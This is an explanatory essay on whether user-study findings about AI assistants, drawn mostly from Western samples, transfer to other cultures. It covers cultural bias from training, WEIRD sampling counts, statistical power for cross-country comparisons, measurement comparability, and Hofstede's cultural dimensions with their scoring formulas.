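# Whether findings about AI assistance from Western samples hold in other cultures

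## The question and the terms it needs

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are large language models (LLMs). Companies train these models on large amounts of text to produce text, then train them further to answer questions and follow instructions. People in most parts of the world now ask them for advice about work, health, money and family. Researchers have studied how people use and judge this help, but most of their participants have lived in a few Western countries, and Western companies built most of the widely used models. It is not yet clear how far the findings hold for everyone else.

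Suppose a study of American users finds that they prefer an assistant that gives one clear recommendation over one that lays out several options and leaves the choice open. A company that offers the assistant in Nigeria and Japan has to decide whether to expect the same preference there. The finding *transfers* if it also holds in those countries, in the same direction and at roughly the same size. The American data can't show whether it does, because nobody in Nigeria or Japan took part. Few teams can repeat every study in every country.

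A user who asks an AI assistant whether to leave a job, confront a relative or see a doctor may act on an answer that the assistant's designers tuned to other people's expectations. If the evidence behind the design does not hold where the user lives, the user suffers the consequences.

### How companies make an assistant

Training has two stages. In pre-training, the developer has the model predict the next word throughout a very large body of text and adjusts it slightly after each error. This produces a base model, which can continue a text but does not reliably behave like an assistant. In post-training, the developer gives the model examples of good answers, then asks people to compare several answers to the same request and adjusts the model to give more answers like the ones they choose.

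Western influence can enter at either stage. *Western bias* in a model, as *Mitigating Cultural Bias in LLMs via Multi-Agent Cultural Debate* (2026) defines it, is a tendency to fall back on Western values, norms and practices even when the request names no culture, or names a non-Western one. The text is one obvious source. English was the language of 49.7% of the websites whose language W3Techs (2026), a company that surveys web technology, could identify in June 2026. That is a count of websites and says nothing exact about any model's training text, but *Identity-Aware Large Language Models require Cultural Reasoning* (2025) likewise describes the large training collections as dominated by English and by Western perspectives. People outside rich Western societies are also less likely to read and write, to be online, or to have their writing within easy reach of AI companies, as Atari,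 Xue and colleagues point out in *Which Humans?*

The human ratings have a different problem, because raters can only choose among the answers they are shown. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss". Some people would like a reply that draws on their faith, and others a secular reply about time and healing. If the model almost never produces the religious reply, raters rarely get to choose it, and the developer doesn't learn that some people want it.

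The team, mostly at Meta, checked how often this happens. They asked 15,000 people, in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, to choose among answers that expressed different values, and put the same everyday requests to 21 models. The models' English answers almost always favored secular values and self-expression, and matched only 41% of people's preferences. When a model wrote four answers to a request in the usual way, at least one expressed traditional values about 15% of the time. That rose to 60% when the researchers told the models to write four answers with diverse values.

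Companies also write down how they want an assistant to behave. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes one such document as a shared framework for training and evaluation, so the people who write it also influence the assistant. For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked model answers, and the company compared their rankings with what the document implied. About a third of the participants lived in the United States, and all had to be able to read English, which excludes much of the population of a city like Osaka. OpenAI concedes that for some disagreements, no single default will satisfy everyone.

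How much each stage contributes is unsettled. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, compared the base and chat versions of models from seven families. They described disputes between two countries and asked which side had acted more justifiably. The base version of Qwen 2.5, from the Chinese company Alibaba, was close to neutral on China, while the chat version favoured China at odds of roughly 18 to 1. In six of the seven families, post-training moved the answers in the direction one would expect from the developer's home country. However, only Qwen ended up clearly on China's side, and a base model may have leanings that don't show when it must choose between two lettered answers. Findings about border incidents also may not apply to advice about a job.

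Training a model on local text is not a sure remedy either. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) reports that further training on Arabic text did not move the model AceGPT towards Arab values on a ten-question survey, and that models from China leaned Western on the same survey. The paper attributes much of this to the survey itself, which researchers had given only in English. So at present, neither the language of the training text nor the nationality of the developer reliably predicts how an assistant will answer someone in Lagos.

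### WEIRD samples, and countries as stand-ins for cultures

Concern about narrow samples predates chatbots. In *The Weirdest People in the World?*, Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan (2010) used the word WEIRD for people from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies. They cited a count of the participants in leading journals from six branches of psychology between 2003 and 2007. Of these participants, 68% came from the United States and 96% from Western industrialised countries, which held 12% of the world's population. Research on AI often relies on similarly narrow samples, as Peters and Carman found for user tests of AI explanations in *Cultural Bias in Explainable AI Research*.

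A narrow sample is a problem mainly when people elsewhere respond differently. Henrich and colleagues reviewed experiments that allow comparisons between industrialised and small-scale societies, Western and non-Western societies, Americans and other Westerners, and university-educated Americans and other Americans. The usual participants repeatedly fell near the extremes. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, for example, arrowheads at the ends of two equal lines make one look longer. American undergraduates needed one line to be about a fifth longer than the other before they judged the two equal, while San foragers in the Kalahari showed no detectable illusion.

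The review also lists findings that do hold widely, including the recognition of basic facial expressions. It leaves open whether culture, environment or something else produces the differences, and it claims that nobody yet has a principled way to tell in advance which findings will vary. A narrow sample can still support a broad conclusion if there is good evidence that the behaviour varies little, or if the sample sits near the middle of the human range. American users are unlikely to be near the middle where individual choice is involved.

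Some of the reported variation may come from the experiments. Baumard and Sperber (2010), in *Weird people, yes but also weird experiments?*, suggested that people in different societies may have made different choices in the same economic game because they understood the situation differently, not because their psychology differs deeply. Henrich and colleagues partly answered this objection by pointing out that the same methods found similarities in some domains and differences in others. But the objection also applies to AI studies, where a participant who has never used a chatbot may take a request to "rate this advice" as a test of politeness.

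Studies in this literature usually use "culture" to mean "country", which is a rough substitute. Schimmelpfennig, Spicer and colleagues (2024), in *Methodological concerns underlying a lack of evidence for cultural heterogeneity*, illustrate the problem with Many Labs 2, a project that repeated 28 psychology studies with 15,305 people in 36 countries. Its researchers scored each country on how Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic (WEIRD) it was, then split the countries into two groups at the mean. This put Chile in the same group as Germany and Sweden, and Uruguay in the other. Participants received the score of the laboratory's country, even if they had grown up elsewhere. Most of them were students or online workers, and 39% were in the United States.

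Only 3 of the 28 effects differed reliably between the two groups of countries. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues found by simulation that the design had low power to detect cultural differences, and their re-analysis with finer measures of culture did not change the result much. The project is therefore weak evidence in either direction, although people have cited it as evidence that culture matters little. Schimmelpfennig's co-authors include Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan, and the team insists that WEIRD was a "consciousness-raising device" that nobody designed as a scale.

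People within a country also differ a great deal. In each of their five countries, Zhang and colleagues found substantial numbers of people with every combination of secular or traditional and self-expressive or security-minded values. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026) warns that national averages can hide the views of internal minorities. Country is nonetheless what most datasets record. It is sensible to read "Japan" in a result as "the people this study reached in Japan", and to ask who they were.

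### Whether the model changes or the people do

The American finding about clear recommendations might not hold in Osaka because the assistant behaves differently there. Users write in Japanese and mention employers, schools and relatives that reveal where they live, and the model may respond with a softer recommendation or a longer list of options. This is a *model-side* failure of transfer, and it can happen even if people in the two countries have identical tastes. Zhang and colleagues saw a similar effect when some of their models gave more traditional answers in Hindi than in English. Bladon and Bent found that the French model Mistral was biased against France when asked in English and mildly biased towards it when asked in French. The size of that shift is uncertain because the model seldom gave a usable answer in English.

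In a *user-side* failure, the assistant gives the same advice but people respond to it differently. Henrich and colleagues describe an experiment in which European-American children liked a task more, and did better at it, when they had made some small choices about it. Asian-American children were just as motivated when someone they trusted had made the choices for them. The participants were all American children and no AI was involved, so we can't use the result to predict anything definite about Osaka. But it does show that the value of being left to choose, which the imagined study tested, can depend on who is given the choice.

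Researchers can test the model and the people separately. To examine the model alone, a researcher sends it matched requests in several languages, or with several countries named, and compares the answers. To examine the people alone, the researcher shows participants in each country the same answers, carefully translated. A study in which people in each country talk to the assistant in their own language measures both at once. Either could then explain a difference in satisfaction, and equal satisfaction could result from two differences cancelling out. For example, the model might give softer advice in Japanese and Japanese users might prefer it. The remedy also depends on the source, because a company that finds a model-side failure needs to make the assistant behave as intended, while a user-side failure means the intended behaviour is wrong for those users.

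### Differences in level and differences in effect

Even with the assistant's behaviour held fixed, "people in these countries differ" can mean two things. A *level difference* means that the average of some measure, such as trust in AI, differs between countries. An *effect difference* means that a change to the AI changes the outcome by different amounts in different countries. In the invented figures below, people rate their trust in an assistant from 1 to 7 before and after its designers make it state how sure it is of each answer.

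| Country | Trust, old design | Trust, new design | Average of the two | Effect of the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.0 | 4.5 | 4.25 | +0.5 |
| B | 5.5 | 6.0 | 5.75 | +0.5 |
| C | 4.75 | 5.25 | 5.0 | +0.5 |
| D | 5.25 | 4.75 | 5.0 | −0.5 |

Average trust differs widely between countries A and B, but the new design raises it by half a point in both. A company that had tested the design only in A would have been right to expect the same gain in B. Countries C and D have the same average trust across the two designs, so a survey that covered both designs equally would find no difference between the countries. But the new design raises trust in C and lowers it in D, so a study that pooled equal numbers of people from each would show no effect, even though the design changes trust in both.

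Both kinds of difference appear in the experiments that Henrich and colleagues review. In the Dictator Game, one person divides a sum of money with an anonymous partner who cannot refuse. American adults gave away nearly twice as much as Hadza foragers in Tanzania, which is a difference in level. In a public goods game, players pay into a common pot that the experimenter enlarges and shares out equally. When researchers in Zurich let players pay to punish one another, cooperation stopped declining and began to rise. In later experiments with students from a wide range of countries, many players in about half the samples punished those who had given *more* than they had. This wiped out the gain in cooperation, so the same rule change had a different effect. However, willingness to punish people who gave too little was much the same everywhere once the researchers had allowed for age, sex and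 similar factors, so that part of the Zurich finding did transfer.

International surveys of trust in AI measure levels of trust. The company with the American finding needs to know about an effect, which a ranking of countries by trust can't show.

### Two contrasts between cultures

Researchers who try to predict where a finding will fail often start from *individualism and collectivism*, the contrast between putting personal choice first and putting the obligations of family or group first. For example, a woman with an individualist view who is offered a job in a distant city would mainly consider whether she wants it. With a collectivist view, she would mainly consider what the move would mean for her parents, and she might not regard the decision as hers alone. Peters and Carman connect the contrast with how people explain behaviour. One observer might say that a nurse is helping a patient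 because of her wishes or character, and another might say that she is doing it because looking after patients is her role. Psychologists have found explanations based on wishes or character more often in countries such as the United States, and explanations based on role more often in countries such as India, Korea and China. Scales such as Hofstede's give whole countries a score for individualism, but Peters and Carman caution that people within a country vary too much to divide cultures cleanly along borders.

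The other contrast is in how much people put into words. In *low-context communication*, the speaker states the meaning outright. In *high-context communication*, the listener infers much of it from the situation and the relationship. A guest who cannot come to dinner might say "No, I'm busy on Saturday", or might say "Saturday could be a little difficult" and expect the host to understand that as a refusal. An assistant that takes the second reply literally may offer to help rearrange Saturday. The anthropologist Edward T. Hall introduced the idea in 1959. He placed Japan towards the high-context end and the United States towards the low-context end, but also described both kinds of situation within Japan. A 2008 meta-analysis concluded that his model was unsubstantiated and underdeveloped. The terms are useful for describing a particular message, but there is much less support for using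 them to classify countries.

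## Working out how far a user study's results reach

To judge how far a result reaches, it helps to separate three groups, as Peters and Carman do in their review of research on AI explanations. The *sample* is the people who took part. The *study population* is everyone who was available and eligible to take part. The *target population* is everyone to whom the researchers want to apply the result. If the researchers chose the sample well, they can use statistics to generalize a result from the sample to the study population. To generalize it to the target population, they also need a reason, beyond the statistics, to think that people who could not have taken part would respond like those who could.

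*Human-centered explanation does not fit all* (2025) reports a study in which people ranked different explanations of algorithmic decisions. Participants were recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and had to be adults, fluent in English and living in the United States. The study population is therefore Prolific users who meet those criteria, a narrower group than Americans in general. Of the 839 responses collected, 698 remained after the removal of those that showed little effort, such as identical answers to every ranking question. More than half of this sample had a university degree. The paper's title names no country, so a bank in Osaka that has to explain refused loans could easily take the paper as advice about its own customers.

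The next step is to find the sentence where the claim extends beyond the sample. It is usually in the abstract or the discussion, and it often combines a bare plural noun with a present-tense verb, as in "users prefer" or "people trust". One of Peters and Carman's examples is a paper that concluded that "human users tend to favor explanations about policy rather than about single actions". Their narrower version is that participants *tended* to favour such explanations. This reports only what the people in the study did, whereas the original also predicts what everyone else will do. The reader can then look for the reason behind that prediction, which is often missing. It could be earlier evidence that the behaviour varies little, or a comparison of the participants with the people who will use the system.

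### Counts of published studies

Peters and Carman checked how common this is in explainable AI, the field that builds systems to give people reasons for an AI's output. They found 206 papers with user studies, published between January 2012 and July 2022, and two researchers classified each one. In 193 papers (93.7%), they saw no sign that the authors had considered whether people from different cultures might respond differently. Ninety-nine papers (48.1%) gave no information about the participants' country or region, and the other 107 gave some. Peters and Carman called a paper's conclusions unrestricted if at least one sentence applied the results to users, people or contexts in general.

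| Who took part | Papers | Papers with unrestricted conclusions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only WEIRD participants | 87 | 63 | 72% |
| Only non-WEIRD participants | 9 | 5 | 56% |
| Both | 11 | 7 | 64% |
| All | 107 | 75 | 70% |

Of these papers, 81.3% had sampled only WEIRD people. The United States appears in 53 papers, India in four and Japan in two. Peters and Carman found no sign that papers with unrestricted conclusions had more diverse samples, whether they compared types of sample or counted countries. Only 20 papers included any non-WEIRD participants, which is too few to rule out a weak relationship. But 56 of the 75 papers with unrestricted conclusions had drawn their participants from a single country or region, so most of the broad claims were not based on broad samples.

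The 70.1% needs careful interpretation because one unqualified sentence was enough to put a paper in that group. Peters and Carman reason that authors revise a manuscript many times and would have qualified the sentence if they had not meant it. This probably overestimates how carefully authors check their wording. Many would surely agree, if asked, that they had tested only Americans. But for someone designing a product from the abstract, the sentence matters more than what its author would say.

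The 81.3% figure excludes the 99 papers that named no country. If all of them had diverse samples, the share of papers with only WEIRD participants would fall to 42%. That is unlikely, because 60 of the 206 papers recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks whose workers are mostly American. The review also covered only publications in English, and Peters and Carman suggest that research published in Chinese may offset some of the imbalance.

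Reviews of the literature did not correct the problem. Of 34 reviews of such studies, 28 did not mention that culture might matter and 32 did not comment on WEIRD sampling. One warned readers against overgeneralising, but Peters and Carman found overgeneral sentences in it too.

Linxen, Sturm and colleagues (2021) made a larger count in *How WEIRD is CHI?*, which covers papers from 2016 to 2020 at CHI, the most prestigious conference in human-computer interaction (the study of how people use technology). In that period, 2,768 papers reported studies of people, but the team could establish the participants' country for only 1,076 (38.9%). Those papers described 1,507 samples, of which 73% came from Western countries. The team found no samples from 102 of the world's 195 countries. Convenience explains much of the Western skew, since 81% of the papers studied people in a country where at least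 one author worked. Linxen and colleagues also observed that authors seldom name the country when readers can assume it is the United States, which is another reason to doubt that the papers with no identifiable country had more diverse samples.

The 81.3% for explainable AI and the 73% for CHI measure different things, so the gap between them is not good evidence for Peters and Carman's suggestion that explainable AI may have the worse problem. Linxen and colleagues counted samples, so a paper that compares one American group with nine Asian ones adds ten to their total. Peters and Carman counted papers and would record the same paper once, as mixed. Within CHI, non-Western samples rose from 16% of the total in 2016 to 30% in 2020.

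Figures for neighbouring fields vary. *How WEIRD is Usable Privacy and Security Research?* (2023) found that most papers in that field had studied only WEIRD countries, without discussing whether geography affected the results. *WEIRD ICWSM* (2024) found that 37% of 420 papers from a conference on social media research relied entirely on Western data, compared with 84% of papers at FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing. Part of the gap may exist because researchers can collect social media posts from almost anywhere without recruiting anyone.

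All these counts stop in 2022 or earlier, before ChatGPT appeared. The evidence for research on today's assistants is patchier. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found seven studies that met its criteria. All seven recruited from online convenience panels, and the paper describes the evidence as overwhelmingly WEIRD and centred on the United States. Two recent surveys about using LLMs for emotional support, *From Chatbots to Confidants* (2026) and *Who Trusts AI with Their Emotions?* (2026), each cover seven countries, all of them Western. None of this work repeats Peters and Carman's count for newer papers, so their percentages may not describe the field today.

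### How many people it takes

A small sample gives only a rough estimate, even for the population it was drawn from. Suppose 30 American users try two versions of an assistant, and 21 of them (70%) prefer the one that gives a single clear recommendation. Another 30 users from the same population would probably give a different figure. The standard error, which measures how much such figures typically vary, is √(0.7 × 0.3 ÷ 30), or about 0.084. The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the result, so it runs from about 54% to 86%.

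With 300 people, the interval narrows to between 65% and 75%. But the interval still applies only to the population the researchers sampled, and only if they sampled it at random. If everyone in the study lives in Ohio, the company would learn nothing more about people in Osaka by increasing the sample to 30,000.

Researchers rarely justify their sample sizes. Peters and Carman (2023), in *Unjustified Sample Sizes and Generalizations in Explainable AI Research*, found no justification for sample size in 88.2% of 220 papers. These papers came from the same search as the 206, so the two reviews are not independent. Small studies are also common. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (2025) reviewed 121 studies, 81 of which had fewer than 100 participants.

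Comparing effects between countries takes far more people than detecting an effect in one. In the simplest experiment, half the participants get the old design, half get the new one, and the researchers compare the averages. They express the effect in standard deviations, a measure of how much individuals differ. They conventionally want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect (80% *power*) and accept a 5% chance of a false alarm. This requires the true effect to be about 2.8 times its standard error. With *n* people in each group, the standard error of the difference between the two averages is √(2/*n*), so detecting an effect of size *d* takes *n* = 2 × 2.8² ÷ *d*² people per group. For an effect of 0.4, that is 98 per group, or 196 in all.

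Now the company wants to know whether the effect is the same in Japan. It needs four groups, two in each country, and has to subtract one country's effect from the other's. Both estimates are uncertain, so the standard error of the difference rises to √(4/*n*), and the company needs twice as many people per group to get the same precision.

| What the researchers want to detect | People per group | People in all |
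|---|---|---|
| An effect of 0.4 in one country | 98 | 196 |
| A difference of 0.4 between two countries' effects | 196 | 784 |
| A difference of 0.2 between two countries' effects | 784 | 3,136 |

If the American effect is 0.4, a difference of 0.4 between the countries means that the effect disappears in Japan. A more realistic worry is probably that it halves, and detecting that difference of 0.2 takes 16 times as many people as the original study.

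A common but unreliable shortcut is to repeat the experiment in Japan at its original size and see whether the result is statistically significant there too. If the true effect is exactly 0.4 in both countries, each study has an 80% chance of detecting it. The chance that only one study does is 2 × 0.8 × 0.2, or 32%, so the countries would seem to differ nearly a third of the time. Researchers who test the difference directly but keep to 98 people per group can miss a real one. If the effect were half as large in Japan, they would detect the difference only about one time in six, and the rest of the time they might report that culture made no difference.

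Even with 3,136 participants, a study comparing Japan and the United States can't show that culture caused a difference in results, because the countries also differ in many other ways. Identifying the effect of culture takes more countries or better information about the participants.

### The case that results carry over

None of these counts shows that a particular finding fails outside the West. A narrow sample leaves a finding untested in other populations, where it may still hold. Peters and Carman expect that people in many non-Western countries would be happier with explanations that refer to an AI's task or context than with ones that refer to what it "thinks". They base this on psychological research on how people explain human behaviour. None of the 206 papers they reviewed had tested it with an AI, and they say that the data are lacking.

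The best-known evidence for expecting results to carry over to other cultures is *Many Labs 2* (Klein et al., 2018), a 36-country project that tested each of 28 findings in about half of its 125 samples. Effects varied between samples by more than chance would explain for 11 of the findings, mostly those with the largest effects overall. The variation was small for most findings, and only one had a tau (the standard deviation of the true effect across samples) above 0.20, the level the researchers treated as moderate. They concluded that the results depended more on which effect they were studying than on where they studied it.

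The project also found that only 15 of the 28 effects were statistically significant and in the original direction when the researchers pooled all the samples. The median effect was 0.15 standard deviations, compared with 0.60 in the original studies. A finding that fails in Osaka may also fail in Ohio, so when testing transfer it is worth repeating the study in both places. A team that repeats it only in Osaka is likely to blame culture for a result that was weak to begin with.

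It is unclear how much *Many Labs 2* should reassure us about culture, because simulations showed that it had low power to detect cultural differences. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues simulated an effect of size 0.35 in the United States that shrank as a country's cultural distance from the United States increased. The comparison of WEIRD with less WEIRD countries detected this change in 28% of the simulations when the effect vanished entirely in the most distant countries, and in 4% when it halved there. The participants were also more alike than one might expect from 36 countries. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues used a measure of cultural distance based on the World Values Survey (WVS), a repeated survey of values in many countries, and found that the average site was 0.055 from the United States, closer than Germany at 0.069.

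They go on to argue that *Many Labs 2* found so much variation between samples that strong cultural differences are a more likely explanation than weak ones. This argument seems less secure, because their simulations treated culture as the only source of variation, while real sites also differ in translation, procedure and the kind of student who takes part. *Many Labs 2* supports only the narrow conclusion that many psychological effects vary little among students and online workers in fairly similar countries.

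Ghai (2021), in *It's time to reimagine sample diversity and retire the WEIRD dichotomy*, objects to the WEIRD label itself, arguing that the world's population does not split neatly into two groups and that "non-WEIRD" fails to capture the complexity of the lives it covers. The label puts a software engineer in Seoul and a herder in northern Kenya in the same category because neither is Western. The CHI figures have a mild version of this problem, since 85 of the 405 non-Western samples came from Argentina, Chile, Israel, Japan and South Korea, which Linxen and colleagues counted as educated, industrialised, rich and democratic.

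*WEIRD-Confucian Comparisons*, which analysed more than 1.4 million scientific abstracts, describes a tendency among psychologists to draw conclusions about non-WEIRD cultures in general from data on Confucian East Asia. Finding the same preference in Ohio and Osaka broadens the evidence, but it does not justify a company in assuming that preference in Lagos. Ghai's objection does not justify narrow samples either, because if there are many kinds of population, adding one from outside the West leaves most of them untested.

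### Whether the answers are comparable

Even if a team recruits enough people in both countries, it still has to make sure that a 5 out of 7 means the same thing in each.

Translation is an obvious difficulty. "Do you trust this assistant?" can mean "Do you believe its answers?" or "Would you give it personal information?", and a translator may have to choose one meaning. *From Chatbots to Confidants* separated users from non-users with a single question about "emotional support", and acknowledges that people may interpret that phrase differently across languages and cultures. Even a faithful translation can fail if the idea itself differs between cultures. Templeton World Charity Foundation's *Beyond WEIRD* gives the example of happiness, which some people understand as calm and harmony with others. A question about whether a chatbot made them "happy" may not measure what the researchers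 intended.

Researchers often have a second translator put the questions back into the original language, which catches translation mistakes but not differences in how people in each country understand the questions. They can also ask a few participants to explain what they took each question to mean. If the survey has several questions about trust, researchers can check whether the answers relate to each other in the same way in each country, which is called *measurement invariance*. Comparing effects requires a one-point step to represent the same change in trust in both countries. Comparing averages also requires people with equal trust to give equal scores, which is harder to achieve.

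People in different countries may also have different habits in answering questionnaires, which can look like differences in opinion. Some people tend to agree with any statement, and others avoid the ends of the scale. If everyone in one country marks one point higher than they would elsewhere, the country's average trust will appear a point too high. An experiment within that country still gives the right effect, because the extra point is added to both groups and cancels out. Avoiding the ends of the scale is more troublesome because it can shrink the measured effect. Suppose a new design moves people's real trust from 4 to 6 on a seven-point scale, but people in one country report only half their distance from the midpoint. Their reported trust will rise from 4 to 5, half the real effect. Researchers can avoid the scale by recording what people do, such as whether they follow the advice.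 *Who Trusts AI with Their Emotions?* recommends checking people's reports against logs of how often they use the system.

Another distortion, the *reference-group effect*, arises because people describe themselves by comparison with those around them. A programmer in one country who consults an assistant every day may disagree with "I rely on AI a lot" because her colleagues consult it every hour. A shopkeeper in another country who uses one twice a week may agree because nobody else on the street uses one. If their answers are typical, a survey will rank the two countries in the wrong order. It is safer to ask on how many of the past seven days someone used an assistant, because the answer doesn't depend on how much other people use one. This effect, too, distorts comparisons of levels between countries more than it distorts the results of experiments, because both groups in an experiment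 live in the same surroundings.

How far a study's results reach also depends on who joins its panel. *From Chatbots to Confidants* reports that its participants differed between countries in age, education and socioeconomic status. Wardatzky, Inel and colleagues (2024), in *Whom do Explanations Serve?*, reviewed 124 papers on explanations for recommendations, such as why a site suggests a particular film. They found that participants mostly came from specific groups that did not necessarily represent the people who use such systems. They also cite evidence that workers on Mechanical Turk are younger and better paid than the average person in their country. Peters and Carman recommend Prolific or LabintheWild, a site built to reach participants in many countries, over Mechanical Turk. Studies would then cover more countries, but the people in each country who find and complete them may still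 be those most like the studies' designers. Where few people are online, those participants are also less typical of their country's population.

Even when the questions and panels are comparable, a difference between countries may come from something other than culture, and prior experience with AI is a likely candidate. Several studies that Peters and Carman cite found that people with a technical background respond differently to AI explanations, and *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) concludes that users' knowledge has a large effect on results. Yet only 34 of the 121 studies in *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* reported what participants knew about AI.

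Differences in people's experience with AI can look like cultural differences. Suppose a new design raises satisfaction by 0.6 points among people who already use AI and by 0.1 among newcomers, in every country. In country A, 80% of participants are already users, so the average gain is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.1, or 0.50. In country B only 20% are, so the average gain is 0.20, less than half as large, even though each group responds the same way in both countries. A company launching this month might not care why, since its gain in B will be 0.20 either way. But if it attributes the gap to culture, it will expect the gap to last, although it should close as more people in B start using AI. Income differences can mislead in the same way, for instance if people who can't afford a lawyer respond differently to legal advice from a chatbot.

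### Measuring each participant's values

A country such as Japan differs from others in its language, income level, school system and history with technology, as well as its values, so comparing countries can't separate these explanations. If the researchers think that individualism explains why Americans prefer a single clear recommendation, they can ask each participant about individualism and test the idea directly.

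If individualism explains the difference between the countries, more individualist people should show the preference more strongly within both the United States and Japan. The difference between the countries should also shrink once the analysis accounts for each person's individualism. If it remains just as large among equally individualist people, individualism, at least as the questionnaire measures it, is probably not the reason. A study that recorded only participants' countries would report a "cultural difference" in either case. Testing these predictions again means testing differences between effects, which requires large samples.

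Peters and Carman recommend recording each participant's nationality, ethnic background, country of residence and home language, adding questions about the relevant value, and seeing which best predicts the response to an AI's explanations. They suggest adapting the value questions of the Dutch social psychologist Geert Hofstede. That suggestion is doubtful, because his scores describe differences between countries, and assuming that they also describe differences between individuals is the ecological fallacy. A scale that researchers have tested on individuals would be better. Picking the strongest predictor also favours whatever the study measured most accurately. People rarely make mistakes about where they live, but a few questions measure individualism only roughly, so country may predict the response better even when values are the real cause.

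Some evidence suggests that the country label hides relevant differences. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues found that almost 16% of participants in *Many Labs 2* were born outside the country where they took part. At the site in the United Arab Emirates, the figure was 61%. In the American samples, migrants and non-migrants behaved differently in 12 of the 23 studies that the team could analyse, although this was an exploratory result from one country. When the team re-analysed the data by country of birth, they found no additional cultural variation, but they had to drop 1,735 people whose birth countries had too few participants, and people born in the same country can also differ in relevant ways.

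Researchers can measure participants' values but can't assign them at random, so individualist participants may also be younger, richer or more used to AI, and the analysis has to allow for that. As with any questionnaire, habits of agreeing or avoiding extremes can also affect the answers. Some cultural influence may not show up in personal values. An employee who privately wants a blunt answer from an AI assistant may still choose the tactful version for a message to her manager, because everyone in the office expects tact. If measured values don't account for a difference between two countries, shared expectations like these remain a possible cause.

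## Scoring countries on Hofstede's dimensions

Studies that don't measure participants' own values often use a published score for their country instead. Most of these scores come from the work of Geert Hofstede (1928–2020), who scored countries on a few dimensions of culture. Gerlach and Eriksson (2021), in *Measuring Cultural Dimensions*, call his framework arguably the most influential of its kind and note that thousands of empirical studies have used it. A company could use the scores to guess where the American finding about clear recommendations will fail. That guess is useful only if the scores measure real differences between countries and those differences affect how people use an assistant.

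### From an IBM staff survey to six dimensions

IBM surveyed its employees around the world between 1967 and 1973. Hofstede, a psychologist at the company, began his research with more than 100,000 of the questionnaires, as he recounts in BBVA OpenMind's *The concept of culture*. For his 1980 book *Culture's Consequences*, he compared employees in seven types of job across 40 of IBM's national subsidiaries. Because these employees had the same employer and similar work, he took differences between the countries' average answers to reflect nationality. Countries' averages on some questions tended to rise and fall together, and he used these patterns to define four dimensions. The definitions below are Hofstede's, but the examples about AI are only hypotheses.

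*Power distance* is the extent to which the less powerful members of a society expect and accept that power is distributed unequally. Users in a high-scoring country might treat an assistant as an authority and be slower to contradict it when it is wrong. *Individualism* is the extent to which people look after only themselves and their immediate families, instead of belonging to close-knit groups that protect them in exchange for loyalty. Career advice that starts from the user's own wishes might suit people in an individualist country but seem selfish to people in a collectivist one.

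*Masculinity* describes societies that expect men to be assertive and focused on material success, and women to be modest and concerned with the quality of life. A "feminine" society expects both to be modest and concerned with the quality of life. The dimension is now also called "motivation towards achievement and success". Learners in a high-scoring country might work harder for an AI tutor that ranks them against other learners. *Uncertainty avoidance* is how threatened people feel by ambiguous or unknown situations. Users in a high-scoring country might prefer one definite answer to a list of options. They might also avoid AI altogether because they can't predict what it will do, so the same score can lead to opposite hypotheses.

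Hofstede added *long-term orientation* after Michael Harris Bond, a psychologist in Hong Kong, ran an international survey with questions about Chinese values. High-scoring societies encourage thrift and perseverance for the sake of future rewards, while low-scoring ones put more weight on tradition, saving face and social obligations. Students in a high-scoring country might be more patient with a tutor that makes them work through a problem before giving the answer.

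The sixth dimension, *indulgence*, is one of three that Michael Minkov proposed in 2007 after combining older surveys with newer ones. Indulgent societies let people enjoy life relatively freely, while restrained ones control this. People in an indulgent country might use a chatbot more for entertainment. Hofstede adopted indulgence because it was unrelated to the existing five dimensions. He rejected another of Minkov's proposals because it largely repeated power distance and collectivism, with a correlation of 0.74 with each.

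### Calculating a score

Researchers who want new scores use the Values Survey Module (VSM), a questionnaire that Hofstede first published in 1980 and last revised in 2013. In the current version, people answer 24 questions about values and feelings, four for each dimension, on a scale from 1 to 5. The *Values Survey Module 2013 Manual* (Hofstede and Minkov, 2013) gives a formula for each dimension. In the formulas, *m07* is a country's average answer to question 07, and *C* is a constant that the researcher chooses.

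| Dimension | What the questions ask about | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Power distance | Whether the boss consults you (07), a boss you can respect (02), fear of contradicting the boss (20), avoiding having two bosses (23) | 35(m07 − m02) + 25(m20 − m23) + C |
| Individualism | Job security (04), time for personal life (01), a job your family and friends respect (09), interesting work (06) | 35(m04 − m01) + 35(m09 − m06) + C |
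| Masculinity | Pleasant colleagues (05), recognition (03), living in a desirable area (08), promotion (10) | 35(m05 − m03) + 35(m08 − m10) + C |
| Uncertainty avoidance | Health (18), nervousness (15), managers who lack precise answers (21), never breaking company rules (24) | 40(m18 − m15) + 25(m21 − m24) + C |
| Long-term orientation | Doing a service to a friend (13), thrift (14), national pride (19), persistent effort (22) | 40(m13 − m14) + 25(m19 − m22) + C |
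| Indulgence | Moderation (12), time for fun (11), obstacles to doing what you want (17), happiness (16) | 35(m12 − m11) + 40(m17 − m16) + C |

Power distance in two invented countries shows how the scoring works. Questions 02 and 07 ask how important something would be in an ideal job, and 1 means "of utmost importance", so a higher average means that people care about it less. In country A, the average is 2.40 for a boss who consults you and 1.80 for a boss you can respect. The difference of 0.60, multiplied by 35, is 21. The average is 3.10 on question 20, where 5 means that subordinates are always afraid to contradict the boss, and 2.30 on question 23, where 1 means strong agreement that nobody should have two bosses. The difference of 0.80, multiplied by 25, is 20. Country A's total is therefore 41 before the constant is added.

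In country B, the averages for questions 07 and 02 are 1.90 and 2.00, and those for questions 20 and 23 are 2.50 and 2.90. The total is 35 × (−0.10) + 25 × (−0.40) = −13.5. A researcher who prefers positive numbers might add a constant of 30, which gives A a score of 71 and B 16.5. A constant of 50 would give 91 and 36.5, but the gap would still be 54.5 points.

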